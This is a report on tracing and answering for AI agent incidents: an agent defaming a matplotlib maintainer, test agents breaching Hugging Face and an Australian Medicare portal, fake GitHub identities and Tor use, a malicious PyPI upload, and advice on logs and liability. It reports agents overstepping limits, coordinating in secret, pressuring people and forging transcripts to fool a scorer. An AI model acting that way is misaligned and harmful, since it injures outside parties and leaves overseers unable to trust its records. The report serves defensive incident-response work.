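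The agent's own statements didn't help trace it. In a later comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight.

Shambaugh then asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove ownership. The operator would send Shambaugh a unique key and then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would be good evidence that the sender controlled the account that day, but it wouldn't show what instructions the agent had when it wrote the post. For that, Shambaugh wanted the history of SOUL.md, the file that held the agent's personality instructions.

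About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator claimed to have given it little guidance and said they had not asked for the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh found this believable, but it is only the operator's word, and the operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack.

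The operator also published SOUL.md, which includes lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" that fit the tone of the post. But the file also includes an invitation for the agent to update it, so a single copy can't show which version the agent had loaded that day.

The model is even harder to identify. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The provider that served the request for the post might have been able to find the customer's account, but outsiders didn't know which provider to ask. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the model and the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

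### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion for which it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes them to an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research. The company didn't know who was running the system or which model it used. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published one without safeguards. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

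The agents belonged to OpenAI, so both guesses were wrong. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, but it didn't know the agents in the intrusion were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection three days later. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the steps:

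1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, but had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face.
2. On 20 July, they examined files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them.
3. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation had shown that the intruder had taken them.
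4. Hugging Face reported that two more things from OpenAI's investigation appeared in its own: the hostname of a package server that OpenAI ran, and the same outside storage account.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the reply about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's own report is more careful and says the shared credentials raised that possibility. That caution seems right, because two unrelated attackers can obtain the same leaked credential. They are much less likely to also use the same storage account and leave traces of the same company's server.

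The match came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The day after the match, OpenAI (2026) publicly named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source.

OpenAI started looking when it did partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Without them, it might have started looking later. In late June, staff had already linked suspicious activity to the same hacking test but decided that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

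Hugging Face already had the hostname and the storage account but left both out of its 16 July disclosure. If it had published them, OpenAI could have searched its own records for them immediately. Investigators often withhold such details to avoid warning an attacker, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing that this attacker's operator would want to be contacted.

Hugging Face had an unusually detailed log for a victim. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents left on a code sandbox, and it would have had much less evidence if the agents had deleted those logs.

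### Which of OpenAI's agents did it?

Once Hugging Face knew the company, it was still unclear which agents had done what. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same login for the package server, so the login didn't identify individual agents.

OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

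The agents signed their messages with names they had made up. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task joined under a similar name and assigned work to hundreds of others. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

To match these names to runs, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one run's actions and reasoning. In one, the later agent considers what to call itself so that others won't confuse it with PHASEONE10841.

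OpenAI could also tell the two models' actions apart. It attributes most of the intrusion to the unreleased model and a short list of actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent created a new repository on Hugging Face, and another read ten rows of a protected dataset. Hugging Face couldn't have made this distinction from its own evidence, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for much of it. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the unreleased model and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

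More worryingly, some of the agents had tampered with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries in which the agent ran a different command from the one recorded. In one, the recorded command should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this kind, so the false entries probably don't change the overall story. However, their search missed at least one agent they knew had tampered with its transcript, and they could not rule out subtler cases. They also had to reconstruct many of the times. Because there was far too much text for three people to read, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The transcripts agree with Hugging Face's record on one important point, that the agents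 lost access on 13 July.

The agents' motive was harder to establish than their identity. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents already believed their own tasks were impossible, in which case a stolen solution would have been no use.

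### False identities and reused accounts

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It then created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly questioned the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

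One agent used several accounts in the discussion, so readers would have seen what looked like several people. The agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed them. Counting accounts could therefore overestimate the number of agents involved in the pressure campaign and underestimate the number that had used any one account.

Such a handover would be hard to detect from GitHub's records. The login would still be valid, and so would new signatures if the first agent had passed on its signing key with the account. An investigator might notice a change in network address, but the agent sometimes connected through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

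AISI's first clue came on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the activity of the agent on that machine, and they soon found the pull request. They had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI then had to find out whether agents had done anything similar in other runs. It had run the test 122 times with seven models and had a transcript of each run. It scanned the transcripts automatically, had experts read them, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The earliest dated from 25 July, so AISI had its answer within about three days.

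AISI was well placed to trace its agents' actions because it had started every run itself. It could begin with a complete list of the agents that might be responsible and search for what each one had done. The maintainer would have had to start with an unfamiliar account and trace it back through Tor to a government laboratory. AISI later told GitHub which activity came from its agents, and the two organizations removed what the agents had left behind. GitHub users who had dealt with the false identities learned that AI agents were behind them only because AISI reported it.

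### A package on PyPI that nobody had traced

OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations.

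In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the Python registry. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. The code copied credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company that scans new packages.

PyPI could see a harmful package and the account that had uploaded it. Claude had created the account for that purpose, using an address from a free email provider. PyPI removed the package without needing to know who was behind it. But someone whose credentials have been stolen needs to know where the credentials went, and only Anthropic's transcript recorded that.

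Claude had decided that the internet it could see was a simulation, so in its reasoning it treated the upload as part of an exercise. A search for agents that admitted to attacking real systems might have missed this transcript. Anthropic instead looked for any evidence that Claude had reached the internet.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic gives no date for the upload to PyPI, but the earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so at least one organisation may have gone three months without knowing.

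### The Medicare portal

The Australian government waited nearly as long to hear about an incident involving an OpenAI agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the access from OpenAI.

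| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described | 88 |
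| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |

OpenAI found the run by reviewing what it described as billions of past training and test runs, which may excuse some of the first delay. The further month it took to send an email is harder to explain. The email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public reports security flaws, so staff could easily have taken it for another tip about a possible flaw rather than a report that someone had already exploited one.

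By 15 September, the agency had confirmed that the weakness was real. That did not confirm, from the agency's own records, that OpenAI's agent had used the weakness or had taken no more than OpenAI said. Investigators could look for a small test file that, according to the email, the agent had created on the server. OpenAI also offered to supply evidence.

Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed more than one Australian government website without authorisation.

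### Would any of the schemes have helped?

| Case | What the affected party could see | Who identified the source | Evidence that identified it | Time from the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | An account, its activity and a blog | The operator, anonymously | The operator's own statement | About a week |
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged actions | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Matching credentials, hostname and storage account | 9 days |
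| AISI | Several GitHub accounts | AISI | A network alert, then transcripts of 122 runs | Up to about 3 days |
| PyPI | A package and a new account | Anthropic | A review of 141,006 runs | Not published |
| Medicare | Nothing it is known to have noticed | OpenAI | A review of past runs | 54 days, and 83 before OpenAI told the agency |

None of these agents presented a credential that named its operator. Most of the schemes in earlier sections require the agent, or the software around it, to do so. Commit labels, delegation tokens and trace IDs work well when an agent acts through the channel its operator set up. Ana's agent did this even when it opened the firewall, because it used the role her employer had given it. An agent that has left its task can omit the label or use another account.

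In some incidents, login records would not have identified the agents. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's credentials, so the records would have pointed to innocent users. The Medicare portal's public interface required no login, so there was no identity to record.

Services could refuse any agent that doesn't identify itself, but an agent can pretend to be a person. Stricter checks on all users would at least slow it down. When Claude tried to register with PyPI, it gave up on one route because it couldn't get a phone number, and then found an email provider that didn't ask for one. To close that gap, email providers would have to require a phone number from every human user too, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

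In the matplotlib case, signed receipts from model providers for the agent's requests could have shown which model wrote the post, and perhaps whether a person had just asked for it. But the operator would have had to keep the receipts and choose to publish them, and somebody who switches providers to avoid being watched is unlikely to do either. Detectors based on style wouldn't have added much, since people had already recognised the account as an agent's by reading its profile.

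Identifiers that the agent can't choose would have been more useful, though mainly to the operators. If OpenAI had given each run its own login for the package server instead of a shared one, investigators could have told the agents apart more easily. A manifest of each run's configuration would have let OpenAI list every run that used the unreleased model. These records would have had to be kept out of the agents' reach, given what some agents did to their transcripts. The records would have helped only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had realised they were looking at the same intrusion.

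If all of an operator's authorised traffic carries a run ID, anything leaving its network without one stands out. AISI's alert worked similarly, since its monitoring flagged Tor traffic as unusual. An operator could set its network to block or flag every unmarked request, whether or not the agent cooperates. An agent working from a home computer, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, would face no such check unless its operator set one up.

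The table probably makes tracing look easier than it usually is. In four of the five cases, the operator was an AI company or a government laboratory that kept transcripts, had staff to search them and decided to tell the victims. A small company or a hobbyist may have no transcripts to search. The table also can't include agents nobody has traced, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not known there was anything to look for.

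## What records do incident responders need?

In Ana's story, both faults come to light a week after the run. Services at other companies are crashing, and her employer's firewall is still letting in traffic from anywhere. The people responding have five tasks, and no single organisation holds all the records they need:

| Task | Fields needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the run | Commit ID, account, run ID, start and end times, cloud session name | Code-hosting site, cloud company, provider |
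| Stop it and revoke its credentials | Run status, every credential and account it used, who can revoke each | Provider for the run, employer for the cloud role, code-hosting site for the agent's account |
| Find related changes | Run ID on each change, configuration hashes, files read and written, whether each action succeeded | Employer and provider |
| Reconstruct why it acted | Request, instructions, permissions, everything the agent read, raw replies, tool calls | Employer for instructions and permissions, provider for the run |
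| Notify those affected | Faulty versions, dates of exposure, connection logs, contact addresses | Library's maintainers, employer, cloud company |

US government guidance covers similar topics. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and coordinating with affected parties. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

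The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), may give an ordinary operator such as Ana's employer more practical help. It lists fields to log, including the time, the identity that acted, the prompt, the reply, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and a trace or session ID. It also makes the organisation using an AI system, not the provider, responsible for detecting incidents.

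### Identifying the run

The responders can start from either change. The commit leads to the provider's agent account and perhaps to a session link, while the firewall entry leads to the `coding-agent` role and a session name. If both records contain `run-1002`, the employer can quickly tell that one run made both changes.

If the cloud entry has no run ID, the employer has to match it to a run by time. This works badly when colleagues' runs overlap and even worse when sessions stay open for days. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot's agent for real work in a code editor. Nineteen spanned more than 24 hours, and the longest about 43 days.

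One run may also continue another's work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that investigators may then have to combine the logs of both runs. Each run's record should therefore include the ID of any earlier run it continues. Without that ID, responders might examine the later run in detail and never see the request that started the work.

### Stopping the agent without causing more damage

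Monday's run ended long ago, but the port is still open and the faulty instructions are still in use. The employer should close the port immediately, since the cloud log already records the rule. It can then revoke the role's active sessions and pause new runs that would load those instructions. The library's volunteers can undo the merge. If a hosted run were still going, the provider might have to stop it.

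Responders need a list of credentials in order to revoke them. Saul (2025), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories. When somebody misuses one, the team can't tell what it gives access to or how to revoke it. An agent may also have created accounts for itself, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Disabling the cloud role wouldn't affect those accounts, and the session log may be the only record that connects them to the run.

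Responders who don't know how far a problem extends may shut down too much. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that this can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". If Ana's employer couldn't tell which runs had loaded the faulty instructions, it might delete the shared role and stop every colleague's agent. Saul describes customers who improvised in this way and did more damage than the attacker, for example by killing an agent and corrupting data that other systems relied on.

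Shutting an agent down can also destroy evidence. For agents with memory, CoSAI's suggested measures include resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history, so it recommends making forensic copies first. Without those copies, a responder may never learn what the agent had stored in its memory.

### Finding every related change

The run ID lets the employer find everything else that Monday's run changed. To find other runs with the same fault, it can search its configuration manifests for the instructions' hash. If it didn't record hashes, it will have to check every run since Friday's edit, including any that loaded the old instructions.

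If the fault is in the provider's harness instead, only the provider can search for affected runs across all its customers. The employer would find only its own, and the engineer whose service crashed would depend on the provider to look.

The records also need to show whether each action succeeded. In Khan and Kumar K S's sessions, the agent requested 3,548 file edits, and 40 of them failed or never finished. Responders who searched only the requests would waste time on changes that never happened.

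A run may build on a faulty change that another run made days earlier. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one had read a file that the other had written. A method that looked for sessions starting within ten minutes of another's end found only six of these pairs, because the median gap between writing a file and reading it was 8.8 days. Responders therefore need to know which files each run read and wrote, preferably with a hash of the contents. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype records only a file's location, so it can wrongly link two sessions if somebody replaced the file in between.

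### Reconstructing why the agent acted

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad action. Calling them "cognitive" doesn't imply that the model thinks like a person.

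To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system (and sometimes access to it), and information about the agent's tools. For the firewall rule, that might mean:

| Type of cause | Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Friday's edit told the agent to change network rules | Both versions of the instructions |
| Contextual factor | The role allowed firewall changes that the task didn't need | The role's permissions on Monday |
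| Contextual factor | A web page told the agent to open the port | A copy of everything the agent read |
| Cognitive error | The agent opened the port to every address when one would have been enough | The model's reasoning and the exact command |

Several of these could be true at once. If the employer kept the instructions but no record of what the agent read, it would probably blame Friday's edit and might never discover a malicious page. CoSAI also stresses keeping the model's raw replies, because rerunning the agent usually won't reproduce them.

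Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate the problem. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices describe the attack but leave out the logs and the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those explanations might call for different fixes.

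Responders need the same evidence to classify the incident, because the cloud log would look the same in each of the three cases below. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an attacker. Opening the port would probably qualify under the old instruction to ask first. It arguably wouldn't under Friday's version, because the employer had told the agent to change network rules if the tests needed it. It also wouldn't qualify if a malicious web page had directed the agent, because the agencies would count the change as instructed.

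### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Responders who ask the agent a week later why it opened the port would be asking a new run, which knows nothing about Monday unless someone gives it the old log or the agent saved a note. Even without either, it could produce a convincing explanation. Accounts that AI systems write with better information can also be unreliable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs "abbreviated or obscured" an agent's decisions, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied an action.

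The reasoning a model writes while it works is more useful, because it can reveal a false assumption or a plan. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Responders should compare it with records from outside the agent, such as the cloud log.

An agent's statement that it has finished a task also needs checking. In the sessions Khan and Kumar K S studied, the agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. In 186 cases (57.8%), their software found no check, such as a test or a trial run, between the edit and the completion. The work may still have been correct, and the developer may have tested it by hand. But "done" in a log is poor evidence that a change works, so responders should look for test results.

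CoSAI suggests using AI to help analyse the evidence but warns that attackers can target such tools. If a web page misled Ana's agent, the log will contain the page's text, which could also mislead an AI tool analysing the log.

### Notifying those affected

The library's maintainers can identify the faulty versions but probably not everyone who installed them, so they would have to publish a warning. Ana's employer needs to know who connected through the open port between 10:31 on Monday and the time it closed the port. It could find out from the database's connection log or the cloud network's traffic log, if it had turned either on. Without them, it couldn't rule out a break-in, and it might alarm customers about a theft that never happened or fail to warn them about a real one.

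A useful notice includes details that recipients can look for in their own logs, such as times, account names, network addresses and commit IDs. Matches between such details connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. The notice also has to make clear that an incident has already happened, which OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal may not have done.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up channels in advance to receive reports from affected outsiders. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims exposed. Because the guidance is voluntary, the engineer whose service crashed couldn't use it to demand records from Ana's employer.

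### A log that reveals tampering

Responders also need to know whether anyone has altered the log. Khan and Kumar K S propose a hash-chained ledger, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of this entry = SHA-256(previous hash + this entry)

With invented values, part of Monday's log might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
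| 1 | 10:29, tests fail | 0000… | 4be1… |
| 2 | 10:31, port opened to any address | 4be1… | 9c07… |
| 3 | 10:33, tests pass | 9c07… | e25d… |

If someone changes entry 2 to "firewall rules read", its hash changes, perhaps to `31fa…`. Entry 3 still contains `9c07…`, so anyone who checks the chain will see that the two don't match.

An agent that can write to a hash-chained log could hide a change to an entry by recalculating every later hash. It could also delete the last few entries and still leave a valid chain. A separate program should therefore write the log and regularly send the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach. An investigator can then check that the log still produces the saved hash.

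In Khan and Kumar K S's test, the software detected a change to one entry in the middle of a 42,398-entry ledger. This is easier than detecting a change by an attacker who recalculates the rest of the chain. Their design also keeps the ledger on the developer's machine, where a coding agent may be able to edit it. And because the prototype built its ledger from existing transcripts, it would have accepted any false entries already in them, like the ones OpenAI's agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack.

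The ledger took up 15.2 megabytes, compared with 76.1 for the original transcripts, and checking the whole chain took about a third of a second. It is small partly because it leaves out prompts, messages, commands and file contents, so responders can't use it to learn why an agent made a decision. For Ana's firewall rule, it would show that a command succeeded at 10:31, but not what the command was.

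### How long the records last

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The table compares these periods with two delays from 2026, the nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion and the 83 days before OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

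| Record | Default lifetime | Still there after 9 days? | Still there after 83 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's inputs and outputs | 30 days | Yes | No |
| The same, with a detected policy breach | Up to 2 years | Yes | Probably |
| Either provider's, under a zero-retention agreement | None | No | No |
| AWS's history of changes | 90 days | Yes | Yes, for another week |
| Google Cloud's equivalent | 400 days | Yes | Yes |

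Both incidents involved OpenAI's own test runs, for which it had kept transcripts. An ordinary customer with the same delays might have had nothing left to search. Ana's employer found its faults within the 30-day limit, but GitHub's record of which account pushed the commit may already be gone, because GitHub keeps it for only seven days. With a 30-day limit, the start of the longest session in Khan and Kumar K S's study could be deleted before the session ended.

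Saul recommends keeping logs at least as long as it takes, on average, to detect an incident. That is a reasonable minimum, but a company that keeps logs only that long will lose some of the records it needs when an incident takes longer than average to detect. An operator that uses a hosted agent should also export its own copy of the logs so it doesn't depend on the provider's retention period.

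### Full logs, secrets and personal data

Storage costs are a weak reason to avoid full logging, at least for text. The original transcripts in Khan and Kumar K S's study covered more than five months of one developer's sessions. A thousand similar developers would produce about 76 gigabytes over the same period, though copies of every web page and document would add to that. Bhave and colleagues found that logs kept in a code repository accumulate quickly and make the repository harder to manage. They suggest keeping full logs of recent work and shortened or compressed versions of older logs.

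Secrets in session logs are a more serious problem. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were human prompts. The rest were messages the agent wrote or inputs it gave to tools, so a filter that checks only what people type would miss nearly all of them. Bhave and colleagues saved their session logs in an open-source project so that others could trace the work. Anyone doing the same should search the logs for credentials before publishing them and replace any they find.

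Logs may also contain customers' personal data and private details about the requester. Ezell and colleagues suggest sharing redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller versions to investigators on request. They recommend storing complete logs for a limited period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and setting longer periods for riskier tasks, such as those involving financial decisions or access to users' accounts. An agent that can change a payment company's firewall seems risky enough to warrant a longer period.

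A sensible compromise is to keep a short record of each run permanently and the full log privately for a few months. Keeping everything forever would create a large store of secrets that someone could steal, but responders would have to guess at causes if they had only a ledger that left out the content of each run.

### A minimum record for a small project

Suppose the volunteers who maintain the library start using an agent of their own. For each run, they could keep a record like this, with invented values:

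```
run           run-17, continues run-16
time          Monday 10:02 to 10:41 UTC
contact       security@library.example
request       issue 482
harness       4.2.1
model         full name from the provider's reply
instructions  version 12, hash c614…
credentials   agent's code-hosting account, upload key 3
changes       commit 7f3a91c…, release 2.8.1 (both succeeded)
tests         passed, build 318
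full log      private storage, hash b80d…, delete after 90 days
```

The record takes up less than a kilobyte. It names the credentials but doesn't contain them, so the volunteers would know what to revoke and wouldn't have another secret to protect. A ninety-day retention period would just cover the 83-day delay in the Medicare case. After that, the volunteers could still find the run and its changes but probably couldn't reconstruct why the agent made them.

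The agent shouldn't write this record itself. Bhave and colleagues found that agents neglected written instructions during long sessions. They recommend saving the session log with a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at each commit. An agent with terminal access can skip a local hook, so a check on the code-hosting site that blocks changes without a record would be more reliable. The project could store the records in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. Git already links commits by hash, so anyone with an earlier copy could detect a later alteration.

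Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants US federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens. Saul similarly advises having staff practise retrieving the evidence. A small project can run this exercise in an afternoon. One volunteer picks a month-old commit, and another tries to find the run that produced it, list the credentials that run used and identify every other change it made.

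## Who answers for a change once it has been traced?

Suppose Ana's employer finds every record it looks for, and they show that Monday's run wrote the faulty library code and opened the port, that it had loaded Friday's instructions, and that Ana had asked only for the library update. That mostly settles what caused the two faults. It leaves open who should apologise to the volunteers, pay for the outages or change how the company uses agents, because an agent can cause a fault but can't pay damages or lose its job.

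Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. In Farrag and Saber's summary, the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Asking who is accountable therefore also means asking to whom. Ana answers to her manager, who can discipline her. Her employer may have to answer to its customers or a court. The library's volunteers can refuse further changes from the agent, but they can't make the employer explain itself. The engineer whose service crashed wants explanations from all of them but has little power to get them.

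Tracing gives a forum facts to ask about, but it can lead the forum to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This could easily happen to Ana if the agent's commits name her as co-author, because hers may be the first human name anyone finds.

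### What the terms of service require

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. All followed the same general pattern, in which customers got whatever rights the provider had in the output and took responsibility for whether it was correct and legal to use.

| Provider | What its terms ask of the user |
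|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate |
| GitHub Copilot | Make sure suggestions break no laws and infringe nobody's rights |
| Anthropic | Accept all the risk of use, with the company's total liability capped at $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |
| Cursor | Cover the company's losses from claims over unauthorised use, legal violations or content the user submits |
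| JetBrains | Cover the company's losses from claims over the user's inputs and outputs |

Anthropic's cap is in its consumer terms, and a company like Ana's employer would probably have a different contract. OpenAI's terms offer business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude mainly criticizes these terms for treating delegation to an agent as just another way of using a tool. That made sense when a developer read each suggestion before accepting it. It makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes, because the customer has less chance to catch mistakes but is still just as responsible for them.

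OpenAI's terms forbid users to present output as human-made when it wasn't. A developer who removes an agent's label and claims to have written the code could be breaking those terms, even in a project with no disclosure rule. It is less clear whether just leaving off the label would break them.

The terms bind only the provider and its customer. The engineer whose service crashed never agreed to them, so they can't take away any claim the engineer's company has against the provider. The terms could still affect who pays in the end, since a customer that promised to cover the provider's losses might have to pay for that claim.

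### A duty to check that leaves no record

GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. Farrag and Saber looked for a record that would show somebody had done these checks, but found none in the documentation for any of the four agents they compared. The existing records show only that somebody committed, approved or merged a change. If a court asked Ana's employer to prove that someone had checked the agent's work, the employer would need other evidence, such as a reviewer's notes.

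The three documents GitHub publishes for customers with volume licences contain no express duty to check output. A hobbyist therefore has a written obligation that a large company, which probably runs far more agents, may not have. The company could still owe a similar duty under general law, or under documents that Farrag and Saber didn't collect.

Other research suggests that the records are thin in practice too. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who read 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged requests, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. A reviewer can read code carefully without leaving a comment, so these figures don't show how many changes went unread.

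An approval is the closest thing to a record that the change was checked, but it may come from a product such as Cursor's rather than a person. GitHub's audit log may flag the approver as an agent, but the documented fields don't show what any approver, human or not, assessed. If the product still runs under the account of the person who set it up, the approval could appear under that person's name.

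Bots have approved and merged changes for years, usually by following a fixed rule, such as accepting a minor update if the tests pass. People had little reason to mistake those approvals for opinions about the code. Cursor's product, by contrast, assesses the particular change, and its approval doesn't show whether the product or a person made the assessment.

Cursor makes customers responsible for evaluating code and also sells them a product that evaluates it. This is consistent under ordinary contract law, because someone who delegates a duty still owes it. A customer who gives the checking to a colleague, a contractor or Cursor's own software still owes Cursor the check. Farrag and Saber accept this reading. It settles who is responsible under the contract, but it doesn't provide evidence of whether anyone did the check. That evidence matters in a negligence claim, where a court would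 ask whether the employer took reasonable care.

Some products do require a person to take part. On GitHub, a person who asks Copilot's cloud agent for a pull request can't approve it, so Ana couldn't approve her own agent's work there. In one of its modes, Claude Code blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block. But of the 15 such controls that Farrag and Saber found, 13 were ones a team could turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass.

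A platform could instead ask reviewers to write down what they checked, but Farrag and Saber note that a compulsory record may show only that people complied with the requirement. Reviewers would soon tick a box marked "I have read this code" out of habit. A short note naming the tests they ran would be harder to fake thoughtlessly, and an investigator could compare it with the test logs.

### What projects ask of the people who submit code

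Open-source projects can set their own conditions for accepting a change, whatever the provider's terms. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule, for example, makes the human submitter take full responsibility. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 GitHub repositories and found scattered rules about AI in some of them. None had project-wide rules on what evidence an agent's contribution needs, who must confirm it and who decides whether to accept it.

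They propose a file in the repository that divides the project into risk zones and lists the evidence required for each. A contributor's agent can assemble the evidence, but the contributor has to confirm it, and the maintainers still decide whether to merge. For Ana's update, the library might require any change to database connections to come with a load test and the name of the person who checked the results.

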